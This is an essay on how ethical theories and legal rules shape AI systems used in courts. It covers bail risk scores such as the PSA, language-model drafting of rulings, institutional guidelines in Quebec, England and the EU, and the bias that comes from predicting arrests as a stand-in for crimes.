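# Encoding ethical values in AI systems used for judicial decisions

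## How courts use AI, and three theories of right and wrong

Judicial AI is any AI system that makes, recommends or informs a decision by a judge, court or arbitrator. Examples include a program that estimates whether a defendant will return for trial and a chatbot that a judge asks to draft a ruling. Both have ethical values built into them. Someone chose which outcome the program predicts and how high a score must be before it counts against the defendant. Someone also determined, on purpose or by neglect, what the chatbot does when a legal rule gives a harsh result. Encoding values in a system means making choices like these, and designers make them even when they think of the work as purely technical.

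### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a defined outcome is, such as a person being rearrested or missing a court date. Its designers use records of past defendants to find which facts correlated with the outcome, then assign points to those facts. For example, if defendants who had recently missed a court date missed the next one unusually often, a new defendant who has recently missed one gets extra points. The judge sees the total number of points. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which informs pretrial release decisions in dozens of US jurisdictions, is one such score.

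In a rule-based legal system, programmers write the law as explicit if-then rules. A program for child support might take the parents' incomes and the number of nights the child spends with each, then apply the formula in the statute to calculate a monthly payment. The program is not trained on past cases. The same facts always give the same answer, and a lawyer can check every step against the statute. Words like "reasonable" are hard to encode because somebody has to fix their meaning in advance.

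Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text by using patterns learned from huge amounts of writing about which words tend to follow others. Their makers then train them further to give the kinds of answers the makers want. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, describes a US appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge called the answer helpful and disclosed using the model, though the point did not decide the case.

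### How far courts have gone by late 2026

Dozens of American jurisdictions use risk scores, but the use of AI more broadly is uneven across American courts. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) compare Brazil, China and the United States in *JudgeGPT*. They describe American courts as the most cautious of the three, partly because of early trouble with risk scores and partly because no single body runs all the courts.

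The best figures on American judges' use of AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, 112 of whom replied. A little over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. Legal research was the most common use (30%), compared with 15.5% for document review. Even if the respondents were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. They probably are not, since judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. Only six appeals judges replied. The figures are also a year old. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that by March 2026 federal judges were exploring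 generative AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

Brazil has gone much further, under the pressure of one of the highest litigation rates in the world. Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) reports a national survey that found AI in 94% of judicial bodies, although the article also gives the figure as 99%. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, provides a more useful breakdown in *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), which covers 157 projects in 43 courts. Of these, 128 began in 2024 or 2025, and 92 were already in regular use. Courts classed 82 as generative and 57 as predictive, and 56 projects produce text such as draft orders and rulings. The predictive projects seem mostly to deal with files rather than people, since the ten leading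 tasks include classifying documents and grouping similar cases but not scoring defendants. These figures don't count rule-based programs separately, and a court that installs a deadline calculator may well not call it AI.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, one of the country's highest courts, has an AI tool called Logos that produces case reports and draft decisions. In November 2026 the court was preparing to train its justices to use it, as Bonin reported in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* (2026).

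Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed judges who work in nearly opposite ways. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho gives Gemini standing instructions that include his usual legal positions, and in repetitive cases he sometimes lets the model go first and checks its work afterwards. Guilherme Madeira Dezem reads the file and decides the case before Claude drafts anything, because he thinks discussing the merits with a machine would bias him. Fabiana Alves Rodrigues generally encourages her staff to avoid AI, and asks them to tell her when they use it and what for. She told Galf that she knows each staff member's weak points, whereas AI text can look fine and be made up.

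In China, the central government largely drives the use of AI in courts. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national "smart court" programme, a Same Type Case Reference system whose software finds comparable cases and drafts judgments, and regional experiments with "robojudges" and predictive bots. The national effort also includes a language model for the judiciary. These are programmes, not counts of judges, so they cannot be compared directly with the Brazilian and American figures.

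### One bail decision

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for breaking into a closed shop at night. He has a warehouse job and a young daughter, and he missed one court date two years ago. The prosecutor wants him jailed until his trial in four months. A risk score puts his chance of rearrest in that time at 30%, and the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people given a 30% risk are rearrested. Should the judge release him?

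Deontology is the view that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, even when breaking them would bring better results. A deontologist would have the judge consider first that no court has convicted the man. Jailing him because other people with similar records got into trouble would punish him for their conduct and use him as a means to public safety. Susilo (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesian Judicial Decisions*, refers to Immanuel Kant's test, which is to act only on a principle that you could will as a law for everyone. A judge might ask whether she would accept being jailed for what people with similar records did if she were the accused. But many deontologists would allow detention if the man had threatened a witness, because the reason would then be something he did himself. The theory is less helpful when duties conflict, such as the court's duties to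 the accused and to a person he may hurt.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected. The judge should count the effects on the shopkeepers the defendant might rob, the defendant himself, his daughter, his employer and the public that pays for the cell. Detaining 100 defendants with his score would prevent the rearrest of about 30 and jail about 70 who would have stayed out of trouble. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad the prevented crimes are, how much harm four months in jail does, and whether something cheaper, such as a text message before each hearing, would get most of the benefit. Jeremy Bentham wanted such calculations to include how intense and lasting each pleasure or pain is, and John Stuart Mill added that some kinds of happiness are better than others. Utilitarians often favor release, for instance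 where jail makes a man lose his job and makes later crime more likely. The standing objection is that utilitarianism gives the defendant no protection when detaining him would have better total consequences.

In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character and sound judgment would do in the circumstances. The tradition goes back to Aristotle, who gave a central place to practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. A wise judge would want to know why the man missed court. Being at the hospital with his daughter is quite different from spending a week in hiding, though both may add the same points to his score. The judge's own character matters too, because she needs the courage to release someone when the newspapers will blame her if it goes wrong. Susilo cites the modern philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought virtues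 grow out of shared practices. On that view, a daily habit of deferring to a score could change what kind of judge she becomes. Critics reply that good judgment is hard to check from outside, and that two admirable judges may treat the same man differently.

The three theories therefore set different requirements for an AI system. A utilitarian needs accurate probabilities and an honest estimate of harms. A deontologist wants a decision based on the man's own acts, with reasons he can answer, so she would object even if the 30% were exactly right. A virtue ethicist would find a system useful if it brought up the hospital visit, or at least left the judge time to ask about it.

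### What punishment is for

Bail is decided before trial, so it is not punishment. If a court later convicts the man, it has to sentence him, and people also disagree about what the sentence should achieve.

Lawyers usually speak of four aims of punishment. Desert means giving offenders what their wrongdoing merits, in proportion to the harm and their blame for it. It concerns the crime already committed and draws on deontology; Kant was its most famous defender. Deterrence means discouraging this offender and others by the prospect of a penalty, and incapacitation means keeping the offender where he cannot commit crimes against the public. Both concern future crimes and draw on utilitarianism, since under either aim the suffering is justified only by the crimes it prevents. Rehabilitation means changing the offender so that he no longer wants or needs to offend. A utilitarian values it because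 it reduces crime, while a virtue ethicist values the improvement in the offender's character and would do so even if crime barely fell.

The same fact can support a longer sentence under one aim and a shorter sentence under another. Youth is the standard example. Young people reoffend more often, so a judge focused on incapacitation has a reason to hold a 22-year-old longer, while a judge focused on desert may see him as less mature and less to blame. A risk score is directly relevant to incapacitation but hardly relevant to desert. A court that uses one in sentencing therefore favors incapacitation over desert to some degree, however accurate the score is.

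### Where values enter

It is tempting to say that a score or a draft is only information, and that values come in later with the judge. The arithmetic inside a system may well be neutral. The choices around it are not, and a court or designer meets them in roughly this order:

1. Which task to hand over. Corcioli and Madeira Dezem both use language models, but in some cases Corcioli gives the model the first look, and Madeira Dezem never does.
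2. The target, meaning the outcome that a system is built to predict or improve. Brazilian courts could name up to three aims for each project in the CNJ mapping. They named faster proceedings for 105 projects, better decisions for 51 and easier access to justice for 26.
3. The cost of errors. A false positive flags a person who would not have done the predicted thing, and a false negative fails to flag one who did. Any threshold, the score above which the system recommends a stricter decision, trades one against the other.
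4. Which limits to make absolute. A side constraint is a limit that people must respect whatever they would gain by crossing it. Brazil's ban on court systems that predict reoffending from personality traits works this way.
5. The instructions to a language model, from the maker's training down to the judge's own prompt. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, points out that training on human feedback builds in the values of the people who give it and of the company that employs them.
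6. The judge's role. She may have to give reasons for departing from a recommendation, or for following it, or neither.
7. What to audit. In a November 2025 survey of 51 courts, CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 16 automatically logged the use of generative AI in decisions. Another 18 answered that the question did not apply to them.
8. Who can challenge the result, and with what knowledge. Brazilian courts must now log such use internally, but a judge may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, as Queiroz explained in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (2026). Only 5.5% of judges routinely disclose it, on council data that Motta reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026).

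Catapang matches the theories to stages of development. Duties apply mainly to data collection and training, consequences to monitoring after release, and virtue to the people who do the work throughout. The scheme is useful for engineers but too simple for a court. How heavily to weigh the harm of a wrongful detention is a question about consequences, but someone has to answer it before the system scores its first defendant.

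Judges and designers do not choose freely among the theories. The law binds judges, and much of it records ethical choices that legislatures and higher courts have already made. Sometimes the choice is explicit. Indonesia's 2023 criminal code, as Susilo notes, requires judges to put justice first where it conflicts with legal certainty. US federal sentencing law covers all four aims of punishment without ranking them, but the Supreme Court held in *Tapia v. United States* (2011) that a judge may not lengthen a prison term in order to rehabilitate the offender. Judges and designers therefore often have to work out which values the law already contains and which it leaves open. Under federal bail law, for example, a judge must detain a defendant if no conditions of release will "reasonably assure" his return to court and the safety of others. Congress chose those two aims but put no number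 on "reasonably", so a designer who sets the threshold for detention at 30% is supplying one.

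## Deciding which judicial tasks a machine may do

A court's first ethical choice about AI is which work to give it. Judicial tasks range roughly from transcribing a hearing, through legal research and summarizing evidence, to recommending an outcome, drafting the reasons and deciding the case. Mistakes generally get harder to catch as the tasks get closer to deciding the case. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording, but there is no similar record for checking whether a criminal sentence is correct.

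When a judge asks for a draft matters as much as what the task is called. If the judge in the burglary case has already decided to release the defendant and asks a language model to write up her decision, she delegates only the wording. If she asks before making up her mind, the draft also gives her a proposed outcome and reasons for it. In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 thought experiment about AI judges, Volokh similarly distinguishes a staff attorney who writes the opinion the judge asks for from one who proposes the result.

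### Less delay, lower cost and fewer mistakes

The utilitarian case for AI starts with the harm that delay causes. If the burglary defendant's trial came in two months instead of four, he would spend half as long in jail waiting for it, guilty or not. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted in a May 2026 speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), that AI would bring quicker justice at a more proportionate cost. Volokh adds that cheap AI judging could open the courts to poor and middle-class people who cannot afford them now. Supporters also hope for fewer inconsistent rulings, since a single system can apply the same standard in every court, although it can also spread a mistake to all of them.

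AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend rulings on unemployment benefits. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A fast answer matters a lot to a claimant who is behind on the rent.

Much of the saving from using AI comes from work that officials no longer do, some of which was how they caught mistakes. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, guidelines from Quebec's four levels of court dated August 2026, warns judges that full checking may cancel the apparent gain. If a summary saves a judge three hours of reading and a proper check takes two, she gains one hour. She can gain more by checking less, but then she may miss what the summary left out.

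A stronger utilitarian claim is that a court ought to use a machine that is demonstrably better than its judges. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives an example from outside the courts. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under community pressure, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer. On the utilitarian view, a court makes the same mistake if it keeps a judge who wrongly jails more people than the machine would.

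This argument holds where "demonstrably" can be taken literally. A crew can dig up a pipe and inspect it, and a court can see whether a released defendant came back, but nobody can check in the same way whether a custody arrangement was right for a child. Huq thinks machines could plausibly make only high-volume decisions with enough past data for useful predictions, such as those on bail and welfare claims. That excludes many of the questions that courts now settle at trial. Language models have since become able to argue about almost any legal question, but that doesn't provide the missing way to check their answers.

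A machine can also make fewer errors than human officials but do more harm to the people it gets wrong. If officials get ten of every 100 benefit claims wrong, more or less at random, and a machine gets only eight wrong, all because of false entries in a database, those eight claimants may lose every time they apply unless someone is willing to hear that the database is mistaken. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the general argument that human failings justify using machines, partly because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

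### Is there a right to a human decision?

The deontological argument against letting a machine decide whether to jail someone is that the state owes that person a decision by a human who considers what they have to say and can answer for the result.

Parts of this idea are already law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would guarantee access to a human judge and prevent the output of generative AI from ever being binding.

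Huq, a law professor at Chicago, examined the right in detail and rejected it as a general right. He first had to work out what it could mean. People choose a system's data and design, so in one sense every machine decision already involves humans. The demand only makes sense, he argues, as a demand for human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. He then considered what might justify it:

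- **Accuracy.** Where a human and a machine can do the same task, Huq thinks the machine will often make fewer errors of both kinds.
- **Participation.** People value their day in court even when it changes nothing. But most defendants take part through lawyers, and Huq reads American law as protecting the choice of a representative more than personal involvement.
- **Dignity.** A rushed hearing before a powerful stranger who may dislike you can be humiliating, and some people might prefer an impersonal machine.
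- **Mercy.** A person may hope for it, but nobody has a right to it.
- **Giving reasons.** An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes this case seriously, but warns that human review of every decision has costs of its own, which may outweigh the benefit.

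Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his argument and suggests that public preference for human decisions may fade. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the existing right has failed, on dignity as well as accuracy. But he wants the law to foster human agency in ways beyond keeping humans in the loop.

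Huq's argument about dignity is weaker than it looks, because a judge who humiliates a defendant still has a duty to him, even after breaking it. Calibration alone would not have helped Taylor, since a system can be right about groups of people and still hold a false record about one woman. She needed a person with the time and authority to correct that record, which is a narrower demand than a human decision in every case.

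The demand that someone be able to answer for the reasons is harder to dismiss. A higher court can reverse a judge, and a disciplinary body can ask her to explain herself. The Quebec courts note that generative AI has no such accountability, and tell judges that they may not blame a tool for any error. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone thought about the case. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who agreed with a recommendation would sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Even a conscientious referee would find it easier to agree, and a five-minute review would leave little time to do anything else.

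Canadian law has a useful test for judgments written with AI. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital*, a trial judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions into the reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not put their mind to the issues and decide them independently. Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, applies this test to AI in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* and thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail it. That seems too sweeping, since a judge who reaches her own decision and then has a model write it up has put her mind to the issues. Nevada's five minutes would be much harder to defend under this test.

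### Judging as an office

Virtue ethicists worry instead about what kind of person holds power over others. The retired British Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption accepts AI for summarizing large amounts of material but calls judging a fundamentally human role, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. The Quebec courts similarly describe judging as an exercise of moral responsibility. On this view, jailing someone should weigh on the person who orders it, and a judge who feels that weight will look harder for an alternative.

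Volokh argues that we should judge a machine by its results and ignore its process. If it diagnoses diseases reliably, patients should use it, whether or not we call it intelligent. This is persuasive for a single decision, because the defendant who goes home to his daughter may not care whether the decision involved any feeling.

It is less persuasive about how the work changes a judge over twenty years. Judges test their views partly by writing out their reasons. A judge may start an opinion for one side and find that she cannot honestly finish it. If a model gives her a fluent opinion for whichever side she picks, she loses that warning, and over time she may also lose the skill of testing her views this way. This is a reason to leave the analysis to the judge, but it has little force against using a machine to make transcripts.

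Critics can fairly reply that judges already sign drafts written by clerks. But a judge can ask a clerk what the draft leaves out, and over time learns where each clerk tends to go wrong, as the Brazilian judge Fabiana Alves Rodrigues says of her own staff. Critics can also rightly point out that crowded courts give judges little chance to exercise wisdom of any kind, which can be a reason to use AI that saves them time on paperwork.

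### Volokh's persuasion test

To compare machines with judges, courts need a method that works when there are no agreed correct answers. Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A computer and ten average human performers would each do, say, ten tasks. A panel of perhaps ten experts would assess the work without knowing whose it was. The computer would pass if it did at least as well as the average performer, since that is who it would replace. A computer meant for a supreme court would have to match the experienced appeals judges who usually get that job.

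The panel would assess legal opinions by how persuasive they are. (Volokh treats findings of fact separately.) An AI judge could then write the best argument for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Volokh would introduce such systems gradually. If judges consistently adopted an AI staff attorney's drafts, it would make sense to let it decide cases as a judge.

The blind panel is the best part of Volokh's proposal. It prevents bias against a machine or in favor of a novelty, and it holds the machine to the standard of real judges rather than ideal ones. In 2019 Volokh had to imagine software that could write a good brief, but a court could run the contest today.

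The main objection is that an opinion can be persuasive without giving the real reason for the decision. Suppose an AI judge writes two opinions in an eviction case. In one the tenant wins because the landlord's notice came late, and in the other the landlord wins because the tenant waived notice. The system rates the first at 7.2 for persuasiveness and the second at 6.8, so the tenant wins. The opinion gives the late notice as the reason, but the landlord lost because the opinion in his favor scored 0.4 points lower. On the same facts, he might have won if the first opinion had been less well written. If he appeals, the higher court will review the argument about notice rather than the scores that decided the case.

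Volokh anticipates an objection about the sincerity of an AI judge's reasons. Some human judges certainly decide by instinct and find their reasons afterwards, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a judge who knowingly gives false reasons is breaking a rule of her office, while this AI judge would be working as designed.

Persuasion is also a weak test in practice, because an opinion may be most persuasive when it omits an awkward fact, and a panel that sees only the opinion will not notice. A court could give the panel the full file and the losing side's best argument. It could also rerun the case with one party's brief badly written but the merits unchanged, to see whether the result changes.

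The promotion step needs more evidence than Volokh's proposal requires. If judges adopt 98% of an AI's drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the judges may have stopped reading them. A court could find out which by slipping in some seriously flawed drafts for closed cases and counting how many the judges catch.

### What the public will accept

Courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, so a utilitarian has to consider public trust even if a machine would decide cases better than a human judge. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which ordinary people rated how fair various proceedings seemed. They rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

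People therefore seem to object to an AI judge partly because they want a chance to speak and a reason they can follow, both of which human courts often fail to provide. The participants were reading about imaginary cases, however, and someone who has just lost a child or a home might react very differently. Huq also notes that the link between fair treatment and obedience to the law is less settled than it once seemed. And a deontologist would say that whether a defendant has a right to a human judge does not depend on public opinion.

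### Where institutions draw the line

Few institutions have settled these arguments, but several have had to write rules anyway. The Quebec guidelines, which are recommendations to judges, followed a March 2026 press report about a judgment that cited nonexistent cases. The judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on October 9, 2026. The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, leaves most judicial AI legal but classes much of it as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight.

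| Task | Quebec | England and Wales | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Not until the courts have evaluated a tool | In pilots | Probably exempt |
| Finding law and documents | Only within specified sources | Guidance warns against legal research | Usually high-risk |
| Summarizing evidence | Only if purely descriptive | In pilots | High-risk if it interprets the facts |
| Recommending an outcome or drafting the analysis | Advised against | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | High-risk |
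| Deciding the case | No | No | A human should make the final decision |

Quebec's courts draw the most careful line. They distinguish descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, from normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible. A machine may help only with the first. A model may build a chronology from events the judge has already identified, but it should not choose the events. The distinction is sound, though hard to apply, because any summary leaves something out, and choosing what to omit involves some judgment about relevance. The courts are also strict about drafting. A judge may use AI to correct or translate her own writing, but not a draft judgment.

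Quebec's Superior Court had earlier tried building such limits into the software. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) announced a pilot in which chatbots could translate and find references but would automatically decline to interpret texts, summarize long ones or draft any part of a judgment. A built-in refusal is more dependable than a guideline, which a tired judge may forget, but it does not stop her from using a different chatbot.

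The English judges put more weight on checking. A judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it, according to Rose's (2026) *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled. Pilots have covered chronologies and document analysis, which could easily involve the normative selection that Quebec rules out. The English approach thus depends heavily on judges having time to check. Separate guidance for judges accepts AI for summaries but warns against it for legal research and analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

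Under the EU's AI Act, a system counts as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The category excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. It also excludes some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but should not replace them. A research tool that Quebec would allow on a closed set of documents may therefore carry legal duties in the EU, while a drafting tool that Quebec advises against may be lawful in the EU if its maker and the court meet those duties.

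Private arbitration has gone further in automating decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, and says the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties first check the system's summaries of their claims. The system then analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much the human changed.

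The association says cases finished 20–25% faster in early testing. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports the association's projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%. The two figures may measure different things, but both come from the organization selling the service.

Consent justifies going this far. Both companies must opt in, and either can insist on ordinary arbitration. That answers much of the deontological objection, because nobody is imposing the machine on them. But the parties must consent to the actual arrangement. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* recounts that in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an award that rested on invented authorities, holding that the arbitrator could not delegate his decision. The argument from consent is also harder to apply in criminal courts, because a man in jail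 who can have a machine's ruling today or a judge's next month is hardly choosing freely. The AI Act does not treat consent as an exemption, and it covers similar systems in arbitration when the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

### Placing a new task

New products rarely come labeled "recommendation" or "decision", so a court has to classify their tasks itself. It can do this mainly by asking four questions and assigning each task the highest level that any answer indicates.

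1. Does the system choose what matters? If so, it is at least making a recommendation, even if its maker calls the output a summary.
2. Will the judge see the output before forming her own view? If so, a draft is also a recommendation.
3. Can she check it against the source in the time she will really have? If not, the system is in effect deciding, whoever signs.
4. Would a person harmed by a mistake find out about it, and did that person freely agree to the system? If neither, the court should treat the task as one level higher than it otherwise would.

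The British government plans to test AI that identifies Crown Court cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The system would have to judge what counts as ready, so its list would be a recommendation, even though the task sounds clerical. Court staff could easily check the cases on the list, but to check for missed cases they would have to read all the other files, which is the work the system is supposed to save. For the omitted cases, the system would in effect be deciding, and a defendant in custody could wait months longer without learning why. The court could move the task back toward recommendation by having someone read a random sample of the omitted files each week and by setting a date by which a person must look at every case.

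## Choosing what the system predicts and what it may consider

When a court decides to use a risk score, someone has to choose what it predicts. The judge in the burglary case wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime if she releases him, but nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Police and courts do have records of arrests, convictions and missed hearings, so designers predict one of those instead. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes this substitution in COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use for bail, parole and sentencing. In theory, a judge or parole board wants to know the risk of a violent crime, but COMPAS estimates the risk of rearrest, which can include arrests for minor offenses.

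### An arrest is not a crime

Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime. Police catch half of those people in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A score that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people in the first neighborhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The score will also pass a calibration check, because the check compares it with arrests rather than crimes.

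Drug offenses in the United States fit this pattern. Black people make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests, according to figures that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. Violent crime is more complicated. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where most recorded offenders were Black, police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

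The study covers only crimes known to police, with one offender and one victim, and it cannot show why some places have low arrest rates. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may not cooperate. Either way, a score that predicts arrests could overstate a Black defendant's risk of drug crime and understate his risk of assault, so a single correction for race would not fix both errors.

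Policing also affects the inputs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example of two groups, in each of which 3% of people will go on to be violent. A risk score counts ten factors, such as past arrests. Among people who will not be violent, each factor appears in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed group, because more police contact leaves more records. Of the people the score flags, 64% go on to be violent in the lightly policed group and only 11% in the heavily policed group.

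Designers can instead have the system predict convictions, as Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) did in *A Fairness Scale for Real-Time Recidivism Forecasts*. A conviction requires proof, so a wrongful arrest alone does not count as reoffending. But convictions miss crimes that police never detect or prosecutors fail to prove, and they can be biased too.

### Three scores for the same person

The Public Safety Assessment's developers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their charges and criminal history. It does not use gender. It also does not use race, ethnicity or geography (Laura & John Arnold Foundation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2016).

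The PSA predicts three outcomes separately. Failure to appear means the defendant missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant or did something similar. New criminal arrest means any arrest during pretrial release, including by citation. The PSA scores both of these from 1 to 6, but gives only a yes-or-no flag for the third outcome, an arrest for a violent offense.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each input. Suppose the burglary defendant has one misdemeanor conviction, for shoplifting, and no jail sentence, and that he missed his court date 23 months ago. His points for new criminal arrest are:

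| Input | Possible points | His points |
|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 1 for once, 2 for more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 4 |

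Four points convert to a score of 3 out of 6. Two of those points come from his age, and after his 23rd birthday the same record would give him a score of 2. His job and his daughter don't affect the score.

We can compare him with two other invented defendants. One is a 45-year-old man charged with assault who went to prison for an earlier felony assault. The other is a 21-year-old woman charged with shoplifting who has no convictions but has an earlier shoplifting charge pending.

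| Defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 22, burglary | 4 | 3 | No |
| Man of 45, assault | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Woman of 21, shoplifting | 2 | 4 | No |

The riskiest defendant is the burglar if the court cares most about missed hearings, the woman if it cares about any arrest, and the older man if it cares about violence. The law sometimes makes this choice. Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022) notes that Arizona tells judges to consider both flight and new crime, while New York's bail statute focuses on flight. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one score. Adding them up would mean deciding how many missed hearings are as bad as one violent arrest. Each jurisdiction still needs a policy for turning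 the results into a recommendation.

Violent arrest is hard to predict because it is rare, though it may seem the best target because violence is what the public fears most. According to Pollanen, 2–5% of released defendants in most places are arrested for a violent offense, compared with 20–30% for any offense. Current tools flag people who will have a violent arrest roughly two to six times as often as people who won't. A tool with a ratio of four might flag 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Among 1,000 defendants, 30 of whom would have a violent arrest, it would flag 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so about 11% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the ratio would have to be about 32. A designer therefore has to choose between a target close to what the court cares about and one that a tool can predict fairly well from the data.

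### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the judge jails the burglary defendant, nobody will find out whether he would have come to court. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes appear in the data, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A judge who jails someone who would have come back never learns of the mistake, whereas a mistaken release becomes visible when the defendant disappears.

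Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested what difference this makes, using about 90,000 Pennsylvania cases. Almost every defendant whom judges had denied bail appeared in court, since jail staff brought them there. The researchers tried five ways of handling people in detention:

- Keep the records as they are. The model then treats the people judges trusted least as reliable.
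- Assume that they would all have failed to appear, which treats the judges' fears as facts.
- Leave them out, as if judges had picked them at random.
- Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them. This works only if the data include everything that influenced the judges.
- Give each of them an outcome based on the most similar released defendants, which assumes that the measure of similarity is a good one.

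Switching between these methods changed the predictions more than switching between three types of model did. Nobody can check which method is right, because the missing outcomes never happened. The models predicted poorly even for released defendants, scoring about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

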